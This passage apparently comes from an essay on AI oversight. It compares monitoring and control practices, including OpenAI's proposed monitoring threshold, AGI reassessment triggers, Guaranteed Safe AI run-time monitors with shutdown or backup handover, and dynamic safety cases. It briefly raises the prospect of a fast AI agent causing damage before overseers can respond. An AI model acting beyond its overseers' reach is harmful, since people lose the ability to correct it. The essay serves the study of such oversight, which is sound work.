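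Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed an industry-wide commitment on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. That seems a sensible place to start, because overseers can't rely on signposts in a model's reasoning if they can no longer follow it. OpenAI also argued that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind their rivals.

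Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for reconsidering government and company plans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Planners who assumed a slower timeline would need to revise their assumptions if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research. AI developers are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated, but may be reluctant to publish the figure because of competition and regulation.

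Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because people will dispute what a milestone means and the right response will depend on circumstances. Triggers are compatible with this advice if reaching one commits people only to reassess their plan. That commitment is easy to make, but people can also satisfy it by just holding another meeting. The advice also suits national policy better than it suits a fast agent, which may do the damage before people can meet.

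*Guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches that researchers set out in 2024, aims to prove that an AI system's actions are safe according to a mathematical model of the world. Its run-time monitors check the AI system's own output. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests comparing incoming data with the model while the system runs. If they don't match, the system would shut down or hand over to a trusted backup, much as ModelPlex makes a car brake. The model is in effect a declaration of the assumptions behind the proof. Nobody has such a model for a whole hospital group, but the same article suggests adjusting how far ahead the verified outputs reach to make the guarantees more reliable.

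| Practice | What people or programs watch | Whose plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic safety cases | Claims about a system's safety in use | The developer's plan to deploy it |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Evidence for continuing a run, and the model's actions during it | The developer's plan to train the model, with some direct monitoring of the AI |
| If-then commitments | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The developer's plan to build or release a model |
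| AGI reassessment triggers | Progress in AI | Governments' and companies' plans |
| Guaranteed safe AI monitors | Whether the world matches the model | The AI system's own plan or output |

None of the five has an AI system declare its own plan's assumptions in terms a pharmacist or a board could check. Developers could add this to the existing practices fairly easily. A safety case for an AI system that writes long plans could include the claim that its declarations are usually complete. The hospital group's record of unexpected failures would then be evidence for or against that claim.
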